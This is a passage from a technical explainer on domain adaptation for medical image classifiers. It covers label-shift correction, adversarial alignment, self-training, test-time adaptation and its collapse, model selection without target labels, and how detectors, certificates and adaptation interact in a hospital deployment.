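The guarantee assumes that the density ratio is known, which *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) calls the key assumption. Like the false-alarm limit for conformal p-values, it holds only on average over held-out sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) extends the method to estimated ratios and to guarantees for the particular held-out set a hospital has. A bound that scales with the largest ratio can be far too pessimistic.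 In one of the paper's examples, the ratio is 21 for a small group and about 0.99 for everyone else. Such a bound treats the held-out set as if it were 21 times smaller, but by the rule of thumb above, the weights reduce its effective size by less than a quarter.

### Estimating a change in prevalence

Under label shift, the images within each class look the same at both hospitals, so the classifier should flag the same share of sick patients at both, and the same share of healthy patients. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses this to estimate the target hospital's class frequencies without labels from that hospital.

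Suppose the classifier flags 90% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones on held-out images from hospital A. At hospital B it flags 34% of all patients. If a share π of them is sick, then

0.34 = 0.90π + 0.20(1 − π), so π = (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 20%.

With more classes, the same reasoning gives one equation per class. The classifier can be biased or badly calibrated, as long as its confusion matrix, the table of how often each true class receives each prediction, is invertible. In the example, the classifier must therefore flag different shares of sick and healthy patients.

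A better classifier gives a more precise estimate because dividing by a larger number magnifies sampling error less. With 500 patients at hospital B, the flagged share is uncertain by about 4 percentage points either way, which becomes 6 points after dividing by 0.70. If the classifier flagged 60% of sick patients and 50% of healthy ones, the divisor would be 0.10 and the uncertainty 44 points.

Engineers can then correct the model's probabilities by multiplying each class's probability by the ratio of its new to its old frequency and rescaling the results to sum to 1. If 10% of hospital A's patients have pneumonia, the new frequency is 20%, and the model gives an image a 30% probability of pneumonia, the products are 0.30 × 0.20 / 0.10 = 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.70 × 0.80 / 0.90 = 0.62 for healthy. The corrected probability of pneumonia is 0.60 / 1.22 = 49%. Unlike estimating π, this correction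 requires the model's probabilities to be well calibrated at hospital A.

The correction increases false alarms if the extra flags come from a new scanner instead. For example, if prevalence is still 10% but the classifier flags 30% of healthy patients rather than 20%, it flags 36% of all patients, and the formula wrongly gives a prevalence of 23%.

### Aligning the representations

When inputs from the two hospitals differ in appearance, engineers can align the model's representations of them. Domain-adversarial training (DANN) does this by training a second classifier to identify the hospital from the representation, while training the layers that compute the representation to make that classifier fail.

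Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, achieve this with a gradient reversal layer between the representation and the hospital classifier. Each training step works as follows:

1. The network computes representations for a batch of images from both hospitals.
2. The diagnostic classifier computes its loss on hospital A's images, and the hospital classifier computes its loss on all of them. The reversal layer passes the representations on unchanged.
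3. Both classifiers adjust their own weights to lower their losses.
4. On the way back to the earlier layers, the reversal layer multiplies the hospital classifier's gradient by −λ. These layers therefore adjust their weights to lower the diagnostic loss and raise the hospital classifier's loss.

Suppose that raising one feature slightly would lower the diagnostic loss at a rate of 0.1 and the hospital classifier's loss at a rate of 0.3. With λ = 0.5, the reversed gradient contributes −0.15, for a total of −0.05, so training lowers the feature even though raising it would help the diagnosis. If training converges, according to *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), it reaches a saddle point, where neither the hospital classifier nor the rest of the network can improve its own objective by a small change to its parameters.

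CORAL, short for correlation alignment, adds a penalty for differences between the two hospitals in the features' means and covariances, and it needs no second classifier. If a feature has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1 at hospital A, and a mean of 5 and a variance of 4 at hospital B, a simple version of the penalty is (5 − 2)² + (4 − 1)² = 18. With several features, the penalty also increases if two features rise together at one hospital but not at the other. The penalty can be zero even when the two distributions differ in shape, because it compares only means and covariances.

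Both methods can align the wrong classes, as the two-interval example showed, so they can fail even when the penalty is low or the classifier can't identify the hospital. *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (2025) applies gradient reversal to models for tissue images and cites lower accuracy in identifying the hospital as confirmation that the method works. The lower accuracy confirms only that the representation contains less information about the hospital.

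### Training on the model's own labels

Self-training uses the model's predictions on target images as if they were labels. In the basic form, engineers train a model on hospital A's images, use it to label hospital B's, and train a new model on both sets. They often keep only the confident predictions, and they can repeat the labeling and retraining.

Suppose healthy patients at hospital A have measurements from 0.5 to 3.5 and sick patients from 6.5 to 9.5. Training places the threshold halfway between the two groups, at 5. In each round, the model labels hospital B's patients, keeps the labels of those at least 1 unit from the threshold, and again places the threshold halfway between the highest "healthy" and the lowest "sick" value in the combined data. The table shows what happens if hospital B's scanner adds 2 or 4 to every measurement.

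| Round | Threshold if the scanner adds 2 | Healthy patients misdiagnosed | Threshold if it adds 4 | Healthy patients misdiagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 17% | 5 | 83% |
| 1 | 5.25 | 8% | 4.75 | 92% |
| 2 | 5.375 | 4% | 4.625 | 96% |
| Limit | 5.5 | 0% | 4.5 | 100% |

With the smaller shift, all the confident labels are right, and they move the threshold towards the correct place. With the larger shift, the model confidently labels half of the healthy patients "sick", and each round reinforces the error. The model's confidence is high in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the labels are right.

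Newer methods are designed to limit this accumulation of errors. FixMatch labels a slightly altered copy of an image and trains the model to give the same label to a heavily altered copy. Noisy Student also alters the images, but trains one model fully before using its labels to train the next. Other methods take the labels from a "teacher", whose weights are a slowly moving average of the model's own.

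### The WILDS benchmark

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, tested these methods on eight datasets with realistic shifts. In one of them, Camelyon17, the model has to classify small patches from microscope slides of lymph nodes as tumour or normal tissue. The labelled training images came from three hospitals, and the adaptation methods also received about 600,000 unlabelled patches from the target hospital. Sagawa and colleagues chose each method's settings using labelled images from a different hospital from these four, so no target labels influenced the results.

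All methods in the table except the first also use data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images. SwAV first learns from unlabelled images by assigning altered copies of the same image to the same cluster, then trains on labelled images.

| Method | Accuracy at the target hospital | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training, no augmentation | 70.8% | 7.2 |
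| Plain training | 82.0% | 7.4 |
| CORAL | 77.9% | 6.6 |
| DANN | 68.4% | 9.2 |
| Basic self-training | 67.7% | 8.2 |
| FixMatch | 71.0% | 4.9 |
| Noisy Student | 86.7% | 1.7 |
| SwAV | 91.4% | 2.0 |

Four of the six adaptation methods did worse than plain training. Runs differed so much that CORAL's deficit could easily be chance, but DANN's is harder to explain that way. Augmentation alone gained 11 points, probably because it included random colour changes, which imitate differences in how hospitals stain tissue. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that updating labels in every batch from the start hurt FixMatch's performance, whereas Noisy Student did not update its labels until the first model had finished training.

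Noisy Student and SwAV also helped to classify land use in satellite images from later years. On the other six datasets, which included wildlife photographs, molecules and online comments, no method clearly beat plain training. Faulty code is unlikely to be the reason, because the same implementations, apart from CORAL, beat plain training on a standard test of adapting from photographs to sketches. The contrast suggests that success on that test is a poor guide to performance under realistic shifts.

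### Large pretrained models as rivals

A model pretrained on a broad collection of images may already cope with the new appearance. Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025), in *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, tested this with DINOv2, which had to assign every pixel of a street scene to a class such as "road" or "car". They measured the overlap between predicted and true regions as a share of their combined area, averaged over classes. They used an advanced form of self-training to adapt the model to Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes.

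| Labelled training data | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| One synthetic collection | 71.8 | 79.8 |
| Three synthetic collections | 79.7 | 81.5 |
| One real collection | 77.7 | 80.3 |
| Three real collections | 83.0 | 82.7 |
| Three real collections and 186 target images | 83.5 | 84.7 |

More varied labelled data reduced the benefit of adaptation from 8.0 points to 1.8 with synthetic images, and to nothing with real ones. Adaptation did make better use of a few target labels. With 186 labelled target images, it matched a model trained on all the target labels, sixteen times as many. It also reduced the harm from a poor choice of training data. When Englert and colleagues replaced one of the three synthetic collections with another, the unadapted model lost 3.8 points and the adapted one lost 0.7.

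Hospitals may have more to gain, because pretrained models for tissue images remain sensitive to which hospital an image comes from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) evaluated ten of these models and found that their robustness varied widely. In *AdaptMIL* (2026), Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues adapted classifiers built on three such models. A slide can contain billions of pixels, so the pretrained model computes a representation of each small patch, and a second network combines these representations in a weighted average. The table shows accuracy in detecting cancer on whole Camelyon17 slides, averaged over the two classes and over all pairs of source and target hospitals.

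| Pretrained model | No adaptation | Ordinary alignment | Two-stage alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | 72.8% | 72.3% | 78.9% |
| H0-mini | 81.2% | 70.3% | 89.3% |
| CONCH-1.5 | 96.4% | 86.1% | 95.6% |

Ordinary alignment made all three classifiers worse. Vardi and colleagues think the network made the slides' averages more alike by changing which patches it weighted heavily, without making the representations any more robust. In a related experiment on lung cancer, the 50 most heavily weighted patches received 2.8 times as large a share of the total weight with alignment as without it.

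Vardi and colleagues first align the representations, using a plain average of the patches, and then learn the patch weights from the source hospital's labels alone. This beat training without adaptation in eight of nine combinations of task and pretrained model, while ordinary alignment did worse than no adaptation in seven. Separating the stages helps even without alignment, which the lung cancer experiment with UNI shows: the full method gained 6.0 points, and 1.6 of them remained when the alignment was left out. But the choice of pretrained model can matter more than adaptation, since CONCH-1.5 without adaptation beat both of the other models with it.

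### Choosing settings without target labels

Every adaptation method has settings, such as the strength λ of the alignment and when to stop training. Developers would normally choose the settings that give the highest accuracy on held-out labelled images, but hospital B has no labels. Some published results rely on labels that a hospital wouldn't have. *Selective Prediction Forgetting for Adaptation of Weakly Supervised Localization of Histology Images* (2026) reports that researchers have historically chosen the settings for several adaptation methods by their performance on the target data. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) notes that this was true of all the rival methods in one of its comparisons. The reported gains then come from the best of many training runs, which a hospital couldn't identify without labels.

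Researchers have proposed scores that rank models without target labels. Some reweight the errors on source images by the density ratio. Another, InfoMax, ranks models higher if they are confident about each target image but use all the classes overall. It can't detect swapped classes, because a model that labels every sick patient healthy and every healthy patient sick can be as confident and varied in its answers as a correct one.

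Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, measured how much accuracy is lost when such scores are used to choose a model. They trained more than 80,000 models with ten adaptation algorithms for eleven moves between medical datasets, four of them for diagnosing pneumonia on chest X-rays. The best available model averaged 84.5% accuracy. The model picked by the best of 13 scores averaged 78.2%, and this overstates what the scores would achieve in practice, because Xiong and colleagues used target labels to find the best score for each move. No score was reliable throughout. In one move between two kinds of eye scan, the same score had a rank correlation with true accuracy of 0.88 for one algorithm's models and −0.42 for another's.

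Part of this gap is probably due to chance. Xiong and colleagues picked the best available model on the same images that they used to measure its accuracy, and for brain scans there were only about 100 of these. When many similar models are compared this way, the winner's measured accuracy tends to be higher than its true accuracy. Chance should matter less for the largest gap, 10.6 points, which occurred in a move to a collection of 5,856 chest X-rays of children.

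Whether adaptation beats plain training also depends on the score used to select the model. In one transfer between brain-scan datasets, selecting with each of the eight best scores gave one adapted and one unadapted model. The adapted model was more accurate for five scores and less accurate for three. Adaptation can therefore still improve accuracy without target labels, but a hospital can't rely on it to do so.

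One option is to combine the scores. *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (2026), from the same group, uses each score to pick one model per algorithm, averages the picked models' predictions for each target image, and selects for deployment the single model that agrees most with the result. Over seven moves, this reached 84.5%, compared with 81.5% for the best single score and 90.8% for the best available model. The method assumes that the picked models' errors mostly cancel out. If the new scanner causes most of them to make the same mistake, the method favors a model that also makes it.

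The other answer is to label a few target images. Choosing a model by its accuracy on 5% of the target validation images (25 images for brain scans) raised the average across Xiong and colleagues' eleven moves to 79.5%, and raised accuracy in the move to children's X-rays from 79.1% to 85.0%. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, a 2019 conference paper, argues that anyone who has target labels should train on them instead, which often gives better results. Englert and colleagues' result with 186 images supports this.

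Unlabelled images can make those few labels more useful. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) proposes starting from an adapted model and adjusting it only in the directions in which the two hospitals differ, which the unlabelled data can reveal. The few labels then have to determine only a few numbers. In the earlier example, either the scanner or sicker patients could explain hospital B's higher measurements. A radiologist could find out which by diagnosing a single patient with a measurement between 5 and 6.

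## Adapting a model on the inputs it receives in use

Adapting a model before deployment requires target images at the start, and most methods also require the source data. But privacy rules may stop hospital A from sharing its X-rays, and hospital B may replace its scanner a year after installing the model. **Test-time adaptation** updates a model while it is in use, without source data or labels. Images arrive in a stream, usually in small batches, and the model has to diagnose each batch without waiting for later ones.

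In their survey, Niu and colleagues class this as a kind of test-time learning, which changes the model's state. Test-time scaling instead uses more computation on each input and usually leaves the model unchanged.

Some input streams are much harder to adapt to than others. *GoTTA be Diverse* (Alhuwaider, Alsaedy and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four settings by whether the target distribution keeps changing and whether the mix of classes varies from batch to batch. The easiest is a single fixed shift with images in random order. The hardest combines a changing distribution with batches dominated by a few classes, as when a hospital screens healthy staff one morning and admits emergency patients the next.

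### Recomputing the normalization statistics

Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which subtract each feature's mean, divide by its standard deviation, multiply by a learned scale γ and add a learned offset β. In ordinary use, the mean and standard deviation come from the training data. The simplest kind of test-time adaptation, which several groups studied in 2020, recomputes them on each new batch and leaves all the learned weights unchanged.

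Suppose a feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 at hospital A. Hospital B's scanner doubles every value and adds 1, so the mean becomes 5 and the standard deviation 2. A patient whose value would have been 3 at hospital A has a value of 7 at hospital B. With hospital A's statistics, the layer turns this into (7 − 2) / 1 = 5, which is far too high. With hospital B's statistics, it gets (7 − 5) / 2 = 1, the same result as at hospital A.

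The method goes wrong when the batch has a different mix of patients from hospital A. Suppose a feature averages 0 for healthy patients and 10 for sick ones, and half of hospital A's patients are sick. The mean is 5, so the network can diagnose pneumonia whenever the normalized value is positive. In a batch of only healthy patients, the mean is about 0, so roughly half of them get a positive value and a false diagnosis. A very small batch also causes errors, because its statistics are unreliable. And because all the images in a batch share the same statistics, an attacker who adds images to it can change the predictions for other patients.

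### Making predictions more confident

Tent, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, also adjusts γ and β. It lowers the entropy of the predictions,

H = −Σ p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the probability of class c. A patient with an 80% probability of pneumonia has an entropy of 0.50, and raising the probability to 90% lowers the entropy to 0.33. For each batch, Tent does the following:

1. Normalize the features with the batch's own statistics and make the predictions.
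2. Compute the average entropy of these predictions.
3. Calculate how small changes to γ and β would affect this average.
4. Take one step that lowers it, and use the new values for the next batch.

Like self-training before deployment, adapting a model during use reinforces its own predictions, so it helps when most of them are right. Each step also changes the network slightly, so certificates and detector thresholds computed earlier no longer apply to it.

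Researchers first tested Tent on photographs with artificial corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. Zhou and colleagues repeated this kind of test in 2026, with one corruption at a time. Tent raised accuracy for all 15 corruptions in each of three collections, by an average of 23.0 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C, 14.1 on CIFAR-100-C and 14.7 on ImageNet-C. (The "C" marks the corrupted version of a collection.)

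### Solving an auxiliary task on each image

Test-time training, which Sun and colleagues proposed in 2020, gives the model a second task that needs no labels from a radiologist. In the original version, a program rotates each image and the model has to identify the rotation.

The network learns two tasks, diagnosing patients from X-rays and predicting how an image has been rotated. The tasks share the network's early layers but have separate later layers. Before deployment, developers train the network on both tasks together. When a new X-ray arrives, the program makes rotated copies of it, updates the shared layers to improve the rotation predictions, and then diagnoses the patient with the updated layers. Later versions replace the rotation task with others, such as reconstructing the image.

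Test-time training can learn from a single image, but developers have to plan for it during training, whereas Tent can start from a network that somebody else trained. *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that test-time training took 3,600 seconds to process 50,000 images, while Tent took 110 seconds. Getting better at recognising rotated lungs also does not guarantee that a network gets better at recognising pneumonia, because an update helps the diagnosis only if both tasks require similar changes to the shared layers.

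### How adaptation collapses

Tent's loss reaches its minimum of zero when the model is fully confident in every prediction, whether or not the predictions are correct. The model can therefore minimize the loss by giving every input the same class with complete confidence, which researchers call collapse.

Suppose a batch contains 95 healthy patients and 5 with pneumonia. The model gives each healthy patient a 20% probability of pneumonia and each sick one 60%, so all 100 diagnoses are right and the average entropy is 0.51. Suppose also that Tent can adjust only one offset, which it adds to every patient's pneumonia logit. Lowering the offset makes the predictions for the healthy patients more confident, and raising it does the same for the sick ones. Tent lowers it because the healthy patients are the majority. After the offset has fallen by 2, the healthy patients have a 3% probability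 of pneumonia and the sick ones 17%. The average entropy has dropped to 0.16, but the model now misses all five cases.

The model is also unlikely to recover, because once every prediction is nearly certain, small changes to the offset hardly affect the entropy and the updates become tiny. Niu and colleagues observed this in a real network. On photographs with severe noise, the gradient grew sharply as the network began to assign every photograph to one class, then fell almost to zero. The same network adapted without trouble when the noise was moderate.

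Niu and colleagues compared methods, including their own SAR and SAR², on ImageNet-C at its highest severity, under three conditions that occur in practice. The networks differ in how they normalize features. Group and layer normalization calculate the statistics within each image, so other images in the batch can't distort them.

| Network and stream | No adaptation | Tent | SAR | SAR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
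| Batch normalization, one class after another | 18.0% | 2.1% | – | – |
| Batch normalization, one image at a time | 18.0% | 0.1% | – | – |
| Group normalization, one class after another | 30.6% | 22.0% | 37.2% | 51.7% |
| Group normalization, one image at a time | 30.6% | 21.5% | 34.5% | 53.8% |
| Group normalization, 15 corruptions mixed | 30.6% | 13.4% | 38.3% | 43.3% |
| Layer normalization, one class after another | 29.9% | 47.3% | 58.0% | 64.6% |
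| Layer normalization, one image at a time | 29.9% | 47.7% | 56.3% | 67.4% |
| Layer normalization, 15 corruptions mixed | 29.9% | 16.5% | 57.1% | 61.2% |

Tent's effect varies widely with the type of corruption, which average accuracy doesn't show. When images arrived one class after another, Tent raised the accuracy of the network with layer normalization from 34.0% to 58.2% on motion blur but lowered it from 6.7% to 1.4% on one type of noise. A hospital that tested Tent on one kind of shift would therefore learn little about how it performs on another.

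### Remedies for collapse

SAR skips images whose predictions have high entropy, because many of these produce large, unreliable gradients. For the remaining images, it moves the model toward weights around which the entropy stays low in every direction, so that a bad update does less damage. If the running average of the entropy becomes too small, SAR resets the model to its original state.

SAR² also keeps, for each class, a running average of the representations of the images that the model assigns to that class. The midpoint of these averages belongs to no class, so the classifier should give every class about the same probability there. SAR² penalises departures from this, as well as correlations between features. Its advantage over SAR is largest when adaptation runs for a long time. When Niu and colleagues tested the network with group normalization on all the corruptions in turn,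 without resetting it between them, average accuracy was 30.6% without adaptation, 27.4% with SAR and 49.3% with SAR².

The safest remedy is to reset the model after every image, which makes a gradual collapse impossible but also discards everything the model has learned from earlier images. MEMO, which works this way, reached 31.2% accuracy with group normalization when images arrived one at a time. That was barely more than with no adaptation, and MEMO took about 500 times as long as Tent.

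Another approach rewards variety across the batch. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DOME*, combine Tent's loss with the term

Σ p̄_c log p̄_c,

where p̄_c is the average probability of class c in the batch. This term is lowest when the model uses all classes equally often, and it rises to zero if every image gets the same class. But in the batch of 95 healthy and 5 sick patients, equal use is wrong. Correct and fully confident predictions give the term a value of −0.20. If the model confidently diagnosed pneumonia in 45 of the healthy patients as well, the value would fall to −0.69, so the loss would reward it for 45 false alarms. SAR² is less exposed to this problem because each class average counts once, however many patients are in the class.

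Mixed shifts need a different remedy if the best updates for different shifts conflict. In *MoETTA*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran Tent separately on each of the 15 corruptions and compared the directions in which the parameters moved. The average cosine similarity was 0.69 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle), but one corruption had a similarity close to zero with some of the others. Their method therefore keeps several sets of normalization parameters. A small added layer, the router, picks one set for each image, and the method updates only that set on the image.

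On a mixture of the 15 corruptions, this raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 55.5% to 67.2%. Tent reached 63.2% on the same mixture, although it had collapsed in Niu and colleagues' comparable test. Their transformer started at 29.9%, so Tent had much less accurate predictions to learn from. That may explain the difference, but neither study tested it. MoETTA can also collapse. Its accuracy fell to 26.3% when Fan and colleagues removed a term that makes the router use the sets about equally often.

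### Comparing methods under common conditions

These results come from the methods' own developers, who also chose the settings. In *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), Zhao, Liu and colleagues compared ten methods in a common framework and found that good settings are very hard to choose. Each update changes the model that processes the next batch, so a learning rate that is slightly too high can do more damage with each batch. How much a method helped also depended heavily on the model it started from. Even with the best settings, no method handled all the common types of shift.

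More recently, Alhuwaider and colleagues compared ten adaptation methods on CIFAR-10-C, with a changing distribution and batches dominated by a few classes. The network used batch normalization and had an accuracy of 56.5% without adaptation. All ten methods lowered it. RoTTA, which was designed for such streams, did best at 50.1%. SAR reached about 25%, so its safeguards did not make up for the weakness of batch normalization.

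The study mainly tested whether it helps to adapt the model on a memory, a small store of earlier images, instead of on the current batch. The table shows accuracy with a memory that holds up to 32 images. The class-balanced memory keeps about the same number of images for each predicted class, and the diverse one also rejects images that are too similar to those already stored.

| Method | No memory | Latest images | Class-balanced | Diverse |
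|---|---|---|---|---|
| New normalization statistics | 24.8% | 72.6% | 72.5% | 76.1% |
| RoTTA | 50.1% | 68.9% | 69.7% | 73.9% |
| Tent | 14.8% | 12.4% | 15.7% | 13.2% |

The simplest adaptation method thus did best, once it had a memory. Most of the gain doesn't depend on the diversity that Alhuwaider and colleagues emphasise, since just keeping the latest images brought accuracy to 72.6%. With room for 64 images, a class-balanced memory was as good as the diverse one. On ImageNet-C, which has far more classes than the memory can hold images, a random sample of earlier images worked slightly better for the normalization method. None of the memories made Tent work, because its loss still rewards collapse even when the images are better.

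For hospital B, the results favour modest updates. Recomputing the statistics on a varied store of recent X-rays can correct for a scanner that rescales the features, and it doesn't use a loss that rewards giving every patient the same diagnosis. The store still has to include X-rays of both sick and healthy patients.

### How quickly a model can recover

Zhou and colleagues ask how long a model performs badly after a shift. For each batch, they measure the model's excess loss, which is the difference between its true loss and that of a target model. Among the models that adaptation could reach by small changes to the original weights, the target is the one with the lowest value of a loss that the algorithm can compute without labels, such as entropy.

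Their **recovery complexity** τ(ε, δ) is the number of batches after which the probability of an excess loss above ε stays at or below δ. If τ(0.1, 0.05) = 40, then at any given batch from the 40th on, the model has at least a 95% chance of an excess loss of at most 0.1.

They prove a lower limit for every algorithm that learns only from noisy gradients of the label-free loss, and an upper limit for a simple one that takes one gradient step per batch. When the label-free loss is a perfect guide, both limits are proportional to

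C / (B α² ε),

apart from a factor in the upper limit that grows with the logarithm of the size of the shift. Three quantities besides ε determine the result:

- B is the batch size. Twice as many images per batch halve the recovery time.
- C measures how much the images in a stream resemble their neighbours. It is 1 if they are independent. If the dependence between two images falls at least to a quarter with each step that separates them, the formula gives C = 5, so a batch of 64 is worth only about 13 independent images.
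- α measures how well the label-free loss agrees with the true one about the direction in which to change the weights. Half the agreement means four times the recovery time.

In a simulation with a single weight and batches of 16, recovery took 322 batches at α = 0.05, 77 at 0.10 and 19 at 0.20, close to the predicted pattern. If the label-free loss is also biased, the theory can't guarantee an excess loss below a level set by the bias, however long adaptation continues.

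A second result covers a whole stream with several shifts. The share of batches with too high an excess loss is at most

δ + (number of shifts + 1) × τ / (number of batches).

With δ = 0.05, τ = 100 and four shifts in 10,000 batches, this is 0.05 + 500 / 10,000 = 10%.

The theory makes strong assumptions: the label-free loss is bowl-shaped around the original weights, the updates stay inside that region, and α is positive. Without the last assumption, the target could be a collapsed model, and reaching it would count as recovery. Zhou and colleagues used the labels to measure α on ImageNet-C. As they made the classes in the stream more clustered, α fell from 0.17 to −0.03, and Tent's effect went from a gain of 14.7 points to a loss of 12.7. They conclude that agreement between the two losses determines whether adaptation succeeds.

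The sign of α separated success from failure in these tests, but its size predicted the gain poorly. CIFAR-10-C had the lowest average α of the three collections, 0.07, and the largest improvement, while CIFAR-100-C had an α of 0.71 and the smallest improvement. Hospital B also couldn't measure α without labels.

The result for whole streams also assumes recovery after each shift instead of proving it for the actual stream. It applies only to values of ε above a threshold that rises with the largest change between consecutive batches. If the hospital replaces its scanner overnight, this threshold is about as high as the excess loss that the paper's bound allows for a model that never adapts, so the guarantee is more informative for a scanner that drifts slowly.

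### Betting on a shift before adapting

If the input distribution has not changed, adapting the model can only do harm. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) therefore makes its updates depend on statistical evidence of a shift, which it collects using a test based on betting.

The method needs the entropies of the model's predictions on held-out images from hospital A. For each new X-ray, it calculates the share u of these entropies that are lower than the new one. Like a conformal p-value, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 if nothing has changed. The algorithm starts with an imaginary fortune of 1 and multiplies it after each image by

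1 + λ(u − 0.5),

where it chooses λ, between −2 and 2, before it sees the image. A positive λ is a bet that the model has become less certain. Without a shift, u averages 0.5, so the expected multiplier is 1 whatever the choice of λ, and no betting strategy can expect to make money. The probability that the fortune ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%.

If the new scanner makes the model less certain, the fortune grows. If λ = 1 and u were always 0.7, it would rise by 20% with each image and pass 100 after 26 images. Real values of u vary, which slows the growth. The 1% limit on the chance of a false alarm holds even if the hospital checks after every image for years. Zhou and colleagues call such guarantees anytime-valid for this reason. An ordinary test with a 1% error rate, repeated after every image, would eventually raise a false alarm.

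The bets also determine the updates. When they are close to zero, the model hardly changes. When there is evidence of a shift, the updates move the entropies back towards their distribution at hospital A, whereas Tent minimizes them. Collapse therefore no longer improves the objective. If a model confidently called every patient healthy, its entropies would be much lower than they were at hospital A, and the updates would raise them again.

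Entropy is still only an indirect sign that something is wrong with the model's predictions. If hospital B has more borderline cases, the entropies rise even though the model is as good as before, and adaptation makes it overconfident. If the new scanner makes some sick patients look clearly healthy, the entropies may not change, so the algorithm has no change to detect.

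## Certification, detection and adaptation in one deployed system

Researchers usually test a certificate, a detector or an adaptation method on its own, with the rest of the system held fixed. In a hospital that uses all three, each image passes through every step, and a mistake at one step affects the steps that follow.

### One X-ray from arrival to storage

Suppose an X-ray arrives from hospital B's new scanner. The system handles it in four steps:

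1. The detector scores the image. If the score is above the threshold, the image goes to a radiologist.
2. Otherwise the classifier computes the probability of pneumonia. If it isn't confident enough in either diagnosis, it abstains and the image also goes to a radiologist.
3. If the classifier answers, the system computes a certified radius and refers the patient if the radius is too small.
4. The system stores the image, and engineers later use the stored images to adapt the model.

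The third step acts on the absence of a certificate, which Cullen and colleagues argue is the only reliable information a user can act on. But this step may add little to the second one. In a Lipschitz network, the radius is the margin divided by a constant that is the same for every patient. Radius and margin therefore rank patients in the same order, and a stricter confidence threshold would refer the same people.

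| Step | Mistake | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Accepts a patient with tuberculosis | The classifier must choose "pneumonia" or "healthy" |
| Detection | Flags an ordinary patient | A radiologist reads an image that the model might have got right |
| Classification | Gives a confident wrong answer | The patient gets the wrong treatment or none |
| Certification | Reports too large a radius | A fragile prediction passes as a stable one |
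| Certification | Reports too small a radius | A radiologist reads the image unnecessarily |
| Adaptation | Learns from wrong labels | Every later patient gets a worse model |

If the detector misses a patient with tuberculosis, no later step is likely to correct the mistake. The classifier may label the image "healthy" with high confidence and a large certified radius. If engineers then use self-training on the stored images, the classifier will be trained on this one as an example of healthy lungs. If they also refit the detector to the stored images, it will rate the next patient with tuberculosis as less unusual.

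False alarms affect adaptation too. If the system stores only the images that the detector accepted, the engineers adapt the model only to images from the new scanner that already looked like hospital A's. If it stores the flagged images as well, it also stores more images of tuberculosis patients. The engineers can use the radiologists' diagnoses to remove the tuberculosis cases and train on the rest with correct labels. These labelled images are still not a random sample of hospital B's patients, so the model's accuracy on them is a poor estimate of its overall accuracy.

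### How the methods interfere with one another

A certificate holds only for the weights that the verifier analysed. The toy classifier with the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.5 gave the image (0.50, 0.20) a score of −0.20 and a certified radius of 0.04. If adaptation changes the offset from −2.5 to −2.35, the score rises to −0.05 and the radius shrinks to 0.01, although the label is still "healthy". A change of length 0.02 can now flip the prediction, even though it is within the old certified radius.

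A model that changes after every batch would need new certificates each time, which is practical only if they take little computation, as in a Lipschitz network. If the model also recomputes its normalization statistics on each batch, a certificate for one patient's image would have to cover changes to the other patients' images. Engineers can avoid both problems by adapting a copy of the model, testing it, and replacing the original only if the copy passes.

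The detector's threshold also depends on the weights. Suppose ordinary images have scores spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the threshold is 9.5. If adaptation doubles every distance in the representation, the detector will flag 52.5% of ordinary images. If adaptation halves every distance, a tuberculosis image that used to score 12 will score 6, and the detector will accept it. Engineers therefore have to refit the detector and reset its threshold after each update.

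Resetting the threshold on hospital B's own images is risky because some of them may show tuberculosis. If 10% do, and they all score higher than the rest, a threshold that accepts 95% of the images will accept half of those showing tuberculosis.

Alignment creates a different conflict because it removes the differences between the two scanners from the representation. Suppose one feature has a variance of 0.04 at both hospitals and averages 0 at hospital A and 1 at hospital B. The feature then adds 1² / 0.04 = 25 to the Mahalanobis score of an average image from hospital B. After alignment, the feature averages 0 at both hospitals and adds nothing to that image's score. This is harmless if the classifier now works on images from the new scanner. But if alignment has matched sick patients with healthy ones, the diagnoses are wrong and the detector doesn't flag them. A second detector that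 uses a separate, unchanged network would still detect the new scanner.

Training a model to be uncertain about outliers can create the opposite problem. Outlier exposure, for example, lowered accuracy on altered images of known classes. A detector sensitive to every shift is wasteful even if the classifier is unaffected. If it flags 95% of the new scanner's images and the classifier would have diagnosed 90% of those correctly, 855 of every 1,000 patients go to a radiologist unnecessarily.

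### Choosing which patients a person should see

The share of patients for whom the model gives an answer is called coverage. Referring the least confident cases lowers coverage and usually lowers the error rate among the remaining patients. Suppose the model would misdiagnose 100 of 1,000 patients at hospital B, and the system refers them in order of confidence, starting with the least confident:

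| Patients referred | Coverage | Errors among answered cases | Error rate | Errors caught per additional reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 | 10.0% | – |
| 50 | 95% | 80 | 8.4% | 0.40 |
| 200 | 80% | 48 | 6.0% | 0.21 |
| 500 | 50% | 18 | 3.6% | 0.10 |

Each further reading catches fewer errors. Even at 50% coverage, 18 errors remain because the model was confident about them. Suppose ten of these errors involve patients with tuberculosis.

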